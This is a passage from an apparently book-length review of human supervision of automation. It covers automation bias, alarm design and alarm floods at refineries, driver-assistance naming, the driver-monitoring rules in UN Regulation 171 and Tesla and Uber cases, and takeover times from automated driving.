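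Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator with three tasks should check the one that rarely goes wrong less often, and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often an ideal operator would check that task and find that people check it less. The criticism of the word is fair, since "complacency" implies blame, but operators still miss failures, and the interface has to allow for that.

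Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured automation bias in students doing a simulated flying task. Half had an aid that told them when something needed a response, and all had gauges that the experimenters described as completely reliable. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working from the gauges alone. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

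Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as in laboratory students, who have little to lose. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. A warning in the owner's manual to "remain attentive" is therefore unlikely to help much.

### When an aid does more harm than good

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids to find out how reliable an aid has to be to help. When an aid was right less than about 70% of the time, people performed worse with it than without it. Reliability mattered most when workload was high, apparently because busy people depended on the aid to protect their other tasks. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which draws partly on the same synthesis, puts the threshold at around 75% and notes that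 people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

An aid that is right 65% of the time on yes-or-no questions still gives some information, and a person who weighted it correctly would do no worse with it than without it. The threshold therefore describes how people use aids, and could change with the task, training or display.

People also make poor use of good aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, helped by an aid that gave a yes-or-no answer and a level of certainty. The aid's sensitivity (*d′*, a measure of how well it separates signals from background) was 3, which means about 93% correct if signals appear half the time and the aid is not biased towards either answer. The researchers compared the results with models of how two sources of evidence might be combined. Participants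 performed close to the least efficient models, and much less efficiently than pairs of humans working together.

An invented example shows how such waste can arise. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and the aid 93%. If the person tosses a coin whenever the two disagree, the pair will be right 86.5% of the time. The aid looks useful because the pair does better than the person alone, but always following the aid would do better still.

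### Compliance and reliance

Research on alarms distinguishes two ways of depending on them. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in this narrower sense, means carrying on with other work while it is silent. A driver with a collision warning complies by braking when it chimes, and relies on it by glancing at the navigation screen because it has not chimed.

False alarms mainly reduce compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, while misses mainly reduce reliance, which is assuming all is well when no alarm sounds. A driver who has braked for several false alarms triggered by overhead signs will be slower to brake at the next chime. After the system misses a hazard, the driver watches the road more closely, which is safer but leaves less attention for anything else.

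*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) tested this pattern in a meta-analysis. Compliance rose with the share of alarms that were true (a coefficient of 0.74), and reliance rose with the share of silences that were correct (0.89). People also checked the machine's judgement against other information more often when the machine was less accurate. Schuler then ran an experiment in which 125 participants looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task. They adjusted to alarms and silences separately, learning from feedback after each trial. In this work, participants also accepted less accurate detection to give more attention to tracking, which may be a sensible choice rather than a lapse.

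Compliance and reliance are not fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) compared an aid prone to false alarms with one prone to misses. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to affect only reliance. False alarms also hurt overall performance more. One likely reason is that operators notice false alarms because they are interrupted by them, but may not notice misses.

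Professionals sometimes keep responding to an alarm that is often wrong. Wickens and colleagues studied conflict alerts at five US air traffic control centres in 2009 and found that 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but there was no sign that controllers ignored true alerts or reacted to them later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. They could check each alert against a radar picture and usually had time to do so. A driver with two seconds to brake has less information and less time to judge an alarm.

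### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 intervals, and the alarm sounds in 99% of dangerous intervals and 1% of safe ones. Over 100,000 intervals:

- 100 are dangerous, and the alarm sounds in 99 of them.
- 99,900 are safe, and the alarm sounds in 999 of them.

So 99 of 1,098 alarms are true, or about 9%. An operator who doubts this alarm is right to do so, and training them to believe it would make their judgment less accurate.

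The same alarm is correct in 99% of all intervals, far above Wickens and Dixon's threshold of 0.70. An alarm that never sounded would be correct in 99.9%. Overall reliability is therefore a poor measure of alarms for rare events, and designers shouldn't apply the threshold to them.

The designer can raise the threshold at which the alarm sounds, which reduces false alarms but misses more dangers. The next table assumes that the sensor's readings follow bell curves of equal width in safe and dangerous intervals:

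| Threshold | Dangers detected (of 100) | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Medium | 94 | 6 | 100 | 48% |
| High | 82 | 18 | 10 | 89% |

Silence, by contrast, is almost always correct. Even with the high threshold, only 18 of about 99,900 silent intervals are dangerous. Operators who use any of these alarms will therefore learn to rely on silence, though the high threshold misses almost one danger in five. Laboratory participants can adjust to misses because experimenters make danger common, but a motorist may drive for years before the alarm misses a danger.

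A better sensor can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, as can restricting the alarm to conditions in which danger is more common. If a collision warning operates only when the gap is closing, and danger is present in 1 of 50 of those intervals, then about 67% of its alarms are true at the original 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate.

### Graded alarms

A likelihood alarm has several levels, depending on how probable the danger is. Using the table above, a designer could show an amber light when the evidence passes the low threshold and add a red light and a loud sound when it passes the high one. The red alarm would then be correct in 82 of 92 cases (89%), and amber alone in 17 of 1,006 (under 2%).

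The driver now has good reason to brake at once for red and only glance at the road for amber. However, 17 of the 99 detected dangers trigger only an amber light, and a driver who learns to ignore amber will miss them. Graded alarms suit situations in which the driver has time to glance at the road and doing so takes little effort.

Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey (2014) compared graded and two-state alarms while participants also did another task. People with the graded alarm trusted it more, complied with it more and did better at both tasks. When participants could check alarms against raw data, people with the two-state alarm got worse at their other task, presumably because they spent time checking, but people with the graded alarm did not.

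Telling people how often an alarm is right seems to help less. In Schuler's experiments, participants who were told this changed their behaviour only slightly faster than those who learned from experience. This resembles the weak results for confidence displays in the transparency experiments.

### Alarm floods at Milford Haven and Toledo

A control room may have thousands of alarms, and one fault can trigger hundreds of them. On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

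A valve at the outlet of a distillation column had closed, but the control system showed it as open. Operators kept feeding the column, and liquid overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. An outlet pipe in the flare system then broke. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found in its full investigation report that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, one every two to three seconds. The plant had 2,040 alarms, and its designers had given 87% of them high priority.

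HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists excessive alarms among the causes. The screens also lacked an overview of the process, maintenance was inadequate, engineers had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Better alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion, but an overview comparing the column's inflow and outflow could have revealed the closed valve, much as an ecological display of a water tank reveals a leak.

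On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers. In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) counted more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, and concluded that they delayed the operators' responses to critical alarms and caused errors.

Late in the day, an operator opened a valve to lower the level in one drum. According to the CSB's full report, this sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, into a tower, whose measured level reached 100% in about 14 minutes. The tower overflowed into a second drum, which collects liquid from the refinery's fuel gas, and the naphtha reached the first furnace about 11 minutes later. Two workers released liquid from the second drum onto the ground, perhaps believing it was mostly water.

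The highest-level alarm on the fuel gas drum, an important one, never sounded because the drum's level gauge read too low. The gauge measured the height of the liquid by its pressure, and technicians had calibrated it for a liquid nearly as dense as water. Naphtha is lighter, so the reading stopped at about 67% when the liquid had reached the top of the measured range. The operators, who had thousands of alarms to deal with, could not have seen from that gauge that this one was missing.

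The refinery's hazard studies had identified this kind of overflow. The refinery relied mainly on pressure-relief valves and on high-level alarms that required an operator to respond, and it had no automatic way to stop the flow into the tower or the drum. The CSB called for automatic safeguards as well as better alarm filtering. That seems right, given how little time and how many alarms the operators had, and it fits Bainbridge's rule for fast-developing failures.

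### Alarm limits and how plants perform

After Milford Haven, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems, in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 cover similar ground. *Alarm management by numbers*, by the equipment maker Emerson, reports that all three treat an average of 12 new alarms an hour as the most one operator can manage over the long term. Guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

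At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 125 alarms in ten minutes. Toledo averaged 308 alarms an hour for 12 hours, a rate that would have exceeded the long-term limit for each operator even if 20 operators had shared the alarms equally.

An average limit of twelve alarms an hour allows 288 a day, so one operator could receive 275 in 11 minutes and stay within the limit if the rest of the day were quiet. Plants therefore need to measure alarm floods separately. Emerson notes that the targets come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees, so they are sensible starting points rather than measured limits of human ability. The targets also cover only the number of alarms, not whether they are true or useful, so a plant could meet them by deleting the wrong alarms.

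IChemE's guidance defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act. Engineers can apply this definition by reviewing every alarm in turn:

1. State what the operator should do when it sounds. If there is nothing to do, remove the alarm or move the message to a log.
2. Work out how long the operator has and what happens if they don't act. Set the priority from those two answers, so that only a small share of alarms gets the highest.
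3. Find alarms that merely follow from another event, and suppress them while that event lasts. When a pump stops, for example, the operator doesn't need a separate alarm for low flow, low pressure and low speed.

Alarm suppression can hide real faults. For example, low flow is expected after a pump stops, but it could also conceal a burst pipe. Engineers have to test the suppression logic against combinations of faults, and operators need a way to see which alarms it has hidden.

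Many plants still struggle with alarm management. Norway's petroleum safety regulator (PSA, now Havtil) audited control rooms at 54 offshore and onshore facilities in 2021. Its *Responsibility, expertise and maintenance with control room alarm management systems* describes a series of audits that found alarm systems failing to meet requirements, and other audits that often found high alarm rates and many standing alarms (those that stay active for long periods). The regulator described the same problems in its report on a 2024 audit of drilling cabins on six installations. These findings come from a closely supervised country, though auditors may also look hardest where they expect trouble.

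The Toledo refinery's new owner has since added EEMUA's guidance to its alarm policy. According to CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 21*, the company now analyses alarm floods daily and monthly, and reviews every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. EEMUA released a fourth edition of its guide in December 2024 with new material on remote sites (Plant & Works Engineering, *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems*, 2024).

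### Names that promise too much

Car buyers form expectations of a driver-assistance system before their first drive, partly from its name. Eric Teoh of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five systems that require constant supervision, giving them only the names. He reported in 2020 that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", Tesla's system. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other names, which included "Super Cruise", a General Motors system that did allow hands-free driving.

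The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, taught 90 people about the same system under two invented names. One group heard about "AutonoDrive" in material that stressed its abilities, and the other about "DriveAssist" in material that stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group expected more of the system. The study can't separate the effect of the name from that of the wording, but marketing usually combines the two as well.

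Both studies measured beliefs. Their results make it plausible that names increase overreliance on the road, but owners of differently named cars also differ in age, habits and equipment, so the effect of the name is hard to isolate in crash records.

Authorities have acted without waiting for that proof. In July 2020, a Munich court ruled that Tesla's German advertising of "Autopilot" and its "full potential for autonomous driving" was misleading. A California law in force since 2023 bars carmakers and dealers from naming or marketing partial automation in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car drives itself. In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertising driver assistance.

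In December 2025, in a case it had brought against Tesla, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that the company's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was deceptive. It gave Tesla time to comply before it would suspend the company's licence to sell cars. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

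Courts have also considered marketing when deciding who pays for a crash. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida held Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla's claims encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, but they also criticised its design, so the verdict doesn't show how much weight the jury gave to the name Autopilot.

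Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve certain terms for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. A supplier can then use those terms only after showing that nobody needs to watch the road. The Act also makes it an offence to market other vehicles in a way likely to confuse people about whether those vehicles can drive themselves.

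## Keeping a supervising operator engaged

A driver who knows that a car needs constant supervision may still stop supervising it, because vigilance fades when nothing happens. Engineers therefore build cars with sensors that estimate whether the driver is paying attention. The interface prompts a driver who seems inattentive, and the newest systems stop the car if the driver does not respond.

### The death in Tempe

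On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. In 2019, the NTSB found that a mobile phone had distracted the operator throughout the trip.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never predicted her path correctly. It registered an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second in case of a false alarm, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again with about one second left.

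The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least lessen the impact. It named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and Uber's weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. A camera in the car recorded the operator's face, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

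A live warning during that last glance would have helped little. The glance lasted about five seconds, so a system set to react after five seconds would have sounded as the operator was already looking up. A system that counted repeated glances could have ended the drive much earlier.

### What the sensors detect

Steering torque is the cheapest sign of attention to measure, because cars with power steering already have a sensor for it. A hand on the wheel resists the software's small steering movements, so a lack of resistance suggests that the driver has let go. Because a relaxed driver on a straight road produces very little resistance, the computer has to collect data for a while before deciding whether the driver's hands are off the wheel. In *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for Britain's transport department, Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) report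 that drivers have fooled these sensors with a knee or an object fixed to the wheel, and that an occasional nudge will dismiss most warnings.

Touch sensors in the steering wheel rim react faster. One manufacturer says its sensing mat can distinguish a full grasp from the touch of a palm or finger in under half a second. But a driver can hold the wheel properly while reading a message.

Cameras facing the driver cover that case by tracking the eyes, or the angle of the head when the eyes aren't visible. Software assigns each glance to an area, such as the road, a mirror or the central screen, and checks for long glances away from the road or many short ones close together. Sunglasses, bright sunlight, poor calibration or the rim of the steering wheel can interfere with tracking. Drivers can also buy glasses that block eye tracking.

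Drowsiness matters more when software is driving. ISO/TS 5283-1, *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), reports that many studies have found drivers get sleepier with automation, and that drivers tend to switch it on when they are already tired. A simple drowsiness warning counts how often the car strays from the middle of its lane. This method fails once software steers, because the car's position no longer depends on the driver. Cameras can measure the driver's eyelids instead. A common index, PERCLOS, is the share of time that the lids cover at least 80% of the pupil, so a driver whose eyes are that far closed for nine seconds in a minute scores 15%. A driver who scores that high is already sleepy, so the index is better for detecting drowsiness than for preventing it.

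### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

None of these sensors can tell whether the driver is thinking about the road. The main international rules for assisted driving, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), say in their introduction that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". (UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the body that harmonises vehicle rules.)

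Gaze offers a partial clue to inattention. When drivers are doing a demanding mental task or daydreaming, their glances tend to cluster where the road meets the horizon, and they look less at the edges of the scene. But an attentive driver also stares straight ahead when following a braking lorry. Carsten and colleagues report that carmakers told a European Commission working group that current systems could not detect this kind of inattention.

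A driver can also watch the road and still not act. ISO divides readiness into three parts: being available (awake and able to respond), being engaged in the driving task, and intending to intervene. It cites a test-track study in which 21 of 76 participants crashed into an obstacle with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had trusted the car to avoid it. A camera and a touch sensor would have rated all 21 as attentive. A request to look at the road would not have helped them, because they had misjudged what the car would do.

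It is unclear how much mind-wandering adds to the danger of assisted driving. In one survey of drivers in hospital after a crash, 17% of those at fault reported mind-wandering as a contributor, compared with 9% of those not at fault. ISO notes that these drivers were relying on memory and that nobody knows how often their minds wandered on trips that ended safely. It found no direct evidence that mind-wandering makes partial automation less safe, mostly because mind-wandering is hard to measure.

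### The warning sequence in UN Regulation 171

Earlier UN rules required systems to check only whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. Under Regulation 79, a steering-assistance system had to show a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, add a sound by 30 seconds, and switch itself off within another 30 seconds, even if the driver had collapsed. At 130 km/h, a car covers nearly 2.2 km in that minute.

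Regulation 171 has been in force since 22 September 2024. It covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and it requires them to monitor the eyes as well as the hands. Looking at the dashboard or instrument panel counts as looking away. If the driver keeps looking away at more than 10 km/h, the original version sets these limits:

| Stage | Latest time after the driver looks away | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
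|---|---|---|
| Eyes-on request: a visual message, normally with a sound or vibration | 5 s | 181 m |
| Escalated request: more intense, always with a sound or vibration | 8 s | 289 m |
| Direct control alert: an instruction to take over the steering at once | 13 s | 469 m |
| Response to an unavailable driver: the car begins a safe stop | 18 s | 650 m |

The last limit is ten seconds after the first escalation, not after the direct control alert. A car that then brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs another 217 metres to stop, so it may travel almost 870 metres in all. Manufacturers can warn earlier or skip stages.

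The system must display a hands-on request within five seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel. It may wait up to five seconds longer if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. A sound or vibration must follow within ten seconds of the request, and the car must begin to stop within ten seconds after that. If the driver never responds, the car must therefore begin to stop at most 25 seconds after the driver lets go, or 30 with the extra delay.

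Short glances back at the road are harder to regulate. A glance of 200 milliseconds can count as paying attention again, so under the time limits alone, a driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds without a warning. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with repeated glances, but the original version of its rules lets them choose how.

### Hands off the wheel

A first set of amendments, the 01 series, allows hands-off driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) compensates with a stricter limit on looking away. In hands-off driving, the eyes-on request must come within 5 seconds at speeds up to 60 km/h and within 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. Between those speeds the limit *t*, in seconds, falls in a straight line with the speed *v*, in km/h:

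*t* = 5 − 1.5 × (*v* − 60) ÷ 70

For the motorway car at 110 km/h, this gives a limit of about 3.9 seconds, in which the car travels about 120 metres. With hands on the wheel, the limit stays at 5 seconds, or 153 metres.

Other changes close some of the gaps in the original version. If a driver looks back at the road after an eyes-on request and then looks away again for a second or more within the next two seconds, the system must immediately issue a new request. In hands-off driving, it must also issue a request when the driver's gaze has not moved for a "significant" time, which the manufacturer defines. This might catch some of the blank staring that goes with a wandering mind.

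The 01 series also requires a lockout sooner. The original version required one only after the car had begun to stop for an unresponsive driver more than once in a trip. Now one such stop disables the system for at least 30 minutes of driving, as do repeated direct control alerts or escalated requests.

The same amendments let the car start a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, without the driver's approval. On Sheridan's ten-level scale, this moves lane changing from level 5, where the driver approves, to level 6, where the driver can veto. The car may do this only on a motorway, while the hands-on requirement applies, and if the driver has time to refuse. It may not start a manoeuvre within seven seconds of issuing an eyes-on request. The driver must also confirm, usually once a month, that they have read and understood the instructions.

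A further set, the 02 series, loosens these conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records its adoption. When the 01 series took effect, the United Nations (2025) explained that countries have six months from notification to object, so the 02 series could not come into force before late December 2026.

| Version | Hands off the wheel | Manoeuvres that the car starts | Status in early December 2026 |
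|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Not allowed | Not allowed | In force since 22 September 2024 |
| 01 series | Motorways | Motorways, with hands on | In force since 26 September 2025 |
| 02 series | Motorways | Motorways, including with hands off; other roads with hands on | Adopted, not yet in force |

Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany, and possibly anywhere, to win approval for a hands-off system under the regulation. Many cars will follow older rules for years. Japan's transport ministry planned to make the amended requirements compulsory for new models in September 2029 and for models already in production in September 2031, according to its briefing *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について（UN-R171 関係）* (2025).

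### The dispute over the amendments

When a UN working party endorsed the 02 series in January 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected that the changes invite drivers to disengage while leaving them legally responsible for everything the car does (*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). Its main complaint about the safeguards is that a driver can look at the road without being ready to act. ETSC also wants an EU agency to investigate crashes, because Europe, unlike the United States, does not require manufacturers to report them to a central authority.

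The group had already criticised the five-second limit. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), ETSC's automation specialist called for a limit of 3.5 seconds or, preferably, two. He cited a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away from the road lasting more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He also noted that the EU's general distraction warning for new cars must normally act within 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, so the UN rule was more lenient with the cars that encourage distraction.

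The two-second figure comes from ordinary driving. An assisted car keeps its lane and distance while the driver glances away, which should make most glances less dangerous, except those that coincide with a failure. A two-second limit would also produce many more warnings. A supplier of monitoring systems told Carsten and colleagues that lorry drivers found a two-second threshold annoying, though the supplier cited no study. Drivers who are warned about every harmless glance may start ignoring the warnings, as operators do with other false alarms. On a quiet motorway, 3.5 seconds seems a reasonable compromise. Five seconds is harder to defend in a town, where a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time among pedestrians and cyclists.

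Regulators argue that manufacturers were already selling systems that went beyond what Regulation 79 was written to cover, and that common minimum requirements are better than none. UNECE accepts that drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less. Its remedy is driver monitoring, clear information and a ban on misleading descriptions. It also expects common rules to spare manufacturers duplicate tests. CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, helped to develop the new regulation and welcomed it as an improvement to safety.

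Some governments wanted more evidence. In January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the task force's chair replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The working party's chair said the working party would welcome safety data from any delegation. Neither chair answered the question. Norway also warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. When the working party discussed a new category of "highway-like" roads in May, Norway asked what the safety benefit would be, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

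Approving each lane change is one of the few real decisions left to a supervising driver, and the pilots in the target-recognition experiment seemed to stay more alert when they still had a decision to make. When the car initiates manoeuvres itself, the driver loses that decision. A gaze camera can't replace it, and the monitoring system has to rely on reminders to keep the driver attentive.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

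American regulators have no equivalent of Regulation 171 and act mainly through defect investigations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after several cars using it hit parked emergency vehicles. Autopilot required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and checked that they did mainly by measuring steering torque.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, after NHTSA concluded that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering function off motorways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

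NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data to analyze, an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard for five seconds or more. Those drivers had time to act, so getting them to look up beforehand might have helped more than faster hazard warnings.

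On the same day, the agency opened a new query into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and Tesla had made parts of the remedy optional or let owners reverse them. That query was still open in 2025.

### How drivers adapt to warnings

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial driving automation. It tested whether 14 systems monitored both the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly they escalated their warnings, and what they did if the driver never responded. Eleven systems were rated poor, two marginal, and one, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable. None was rated good. IIHS has reason to think the design features it rated will help, but the ratings don't measure how many crashes they prevent.

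Drivers' reports suggest that a system's design affects how they behave. Carsten and colleagues describe an IIHS survey of people who used three systems. Of those with Nissan's ProPilot Assist, which shares the steering with the driver, 38% said they had never received an attention warning. The figure was 16% for Tesla's Autopilot and 10% for General Motors' hands-off Super Cruise. Super Cruise monitors the driver's eyes, so it may warn of lapses that the other systems miss, and the owners of the three systems may also differ. Still, 44% of Super Cruise users said the system had locked them out for failing to respond.

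Studies on the road show that drivers' habits change with use. The same review describes an experiment with Volvo's Pilot Assist in which drivers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel the longer they used the system. ISO cites recordings of 16 Tesla drivers whose glances downwards and at the central screen rose by 18% immediately after they switched on their car's system.

Drivers also learn how to meet the monitor's requirements. IIHS followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month and together covered more than 19,000 km with Autopilot on. They received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every 5 km. Roughly half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the torque sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Over the weeks, they let fewer warnings escalate but spent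 more of the time around each warning on other activities.

A manufacturer that counted escalated warnings would have seen an improvement over that month because the drivers had learned to respond to the prompt, which is easier than paying attention. A gaze monitor is harder to satisfy by reflex, but a driver can still glance up and return to the phone. The lockout and the repeated-glance rule in the amended UN regulation address this habit more directly than a shorter first warning would.

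There is some evidence that keeping a hand on the wheel helps drivers recover from steering faults, regardless of how well it indicates attention. In an experiment that ISO cites, the steering developed a sudden fault. Drivers with their hands off the wheel steered too much or the wrong way and crossed lane markings more often, while keeping just one hand on the wheel significantly improved recovery. Hands-off systems lose this advantage but are more comfortable and, with a good camera, monitor the driver's eyes better.

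### What crash records show

Partial automation has not been shown to increase or reduce crashes. ISO reports that studies of crash records and insurance claims had found neither a benefit nor a harm. In 2024, IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute examined Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, clearly reduces rear-end collisions.

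These null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because insurance records show which cars have a system but usually not whether it was on. If drivers use the system for a fifth of the distance they drive and it changes their risk by 20% while it is on, their total risk changes by only 4%, which is easy to miss among differences between owners and models. Since 2021, American manufacturers have had to report serious crashes involving these systems, but the reports do not include the distance driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them.

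Hands-off systems with gaze cameras have not eliminated the problem. In early 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. NHTSA opened an investigation that April and widened it in January 2025. The crashes show that a supervised car with a camera can still drive into something its driver should have seen, though two crashes are not enough to determine whether BlueCruise is safer or more dangerous than ordinary driving.

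### What railways do instead

Carsten and colleagues call rail perhaps the closest analogue to road driving. Railways have tried to keep train drivers alert for about a century, originally with a "dead man's" pedal that stopped the train when the driver's foot came off. At Waterfall, near Sydney, in 2003, a train driver had a heart attack, but the weight of his legs held the pedal down and the train derailed at speed, killing seven people. A weight on a steering wheel defeats a torque sensor in much the same way.

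Newer vigilance devices require the driver to do something at intervals. In a common German version, the driver holds down a pedal and must release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If the driver does not, a lamp lights, a buzzer sounds 2.5 seconds later, and the emergency brakes come on 2.5 seconds after that. This reliably detects a driver who has collapsed. It is much worse at detecting one who is daydreaming, because drivers soon learn to work the pedal without thinking, as they do with nudging a steering wheel.

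On British railways, a horn sounds in the cab when a train approaches a signal that is not green, and the driver has to press a button within a few seconds or the brakes come on. Unlike a timer, the horn prompts the driver when there is something in particular to look at. But drivers who pass many cautionary signals can cancel the horn by reflex too, and some have then gone through a red one. The railways therefore added equipment that brakes the train at many red signals even if the driver has pressed the button.

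A car could also tie prompts to events, by asking the driver to confirm a lane change or to check a merging lorry that its sensors have difficulty classifying. The railway's backup is harder to adapt to cars. Red signals are at known locations, so a railway can install equipment beside them, but a supervising driver is there partly for hazards that the car has failed to detect.

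## Handing control back to a person

At level 3, the fallback user may be watching a film when the car issues a takeover request. The car must therefore detect its limits early enough for a distracted person to resume driving competently.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the motorway car is travelling at 110 km/h while its driver watches a film on a phone. The car detects that roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings, and it signals the driver to take over.

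| Step | What the driver does | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Hears, feels or sees it | A silent message on a display, or sleep |
| Look up | Turns from the film to the road | Reluctance to stop watching |
| Regain posture | Puts the phone down, finds the wheel and pedals | Something in the hands, a reclined seat |
| Rebuild situation awareness | Finds the cones, the lorry alongside and the car behind | Dense traffic, poor visibility |
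| Decide | Chooses to brake or change lane | Several plausible options |
| Act | Brakes or steers | No recent feel for the car or the road |

The steps of a takeover overlap, since a driver can search the road while reaching for the wheel. But the driver's hands are usually back on the wheel before the driver understands the traffic. Reaching for the wheel is the same movement in every takeover, and the request alone can trigger it, whereas understanding the traffic requires looking at what is on the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two experiments in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between takeover situations.

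A sensor that detects hands on the wheel signals too early that the driver is ready. Most researchers use a later marker and measure takeover time until the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues treat this as the first conscious input, but that overstates what it shows, because a startled driver can stamp on the brake without having seen the lorry behind.

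### Takeover times in 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45. The distribution had a long tail of slow times.

To find out what makes takeovers slower, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

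| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone* | −1.41 s |

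*Five or fewer studies.

Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. This may be because older drivers react more slowly but are more inclined to take over promptly.

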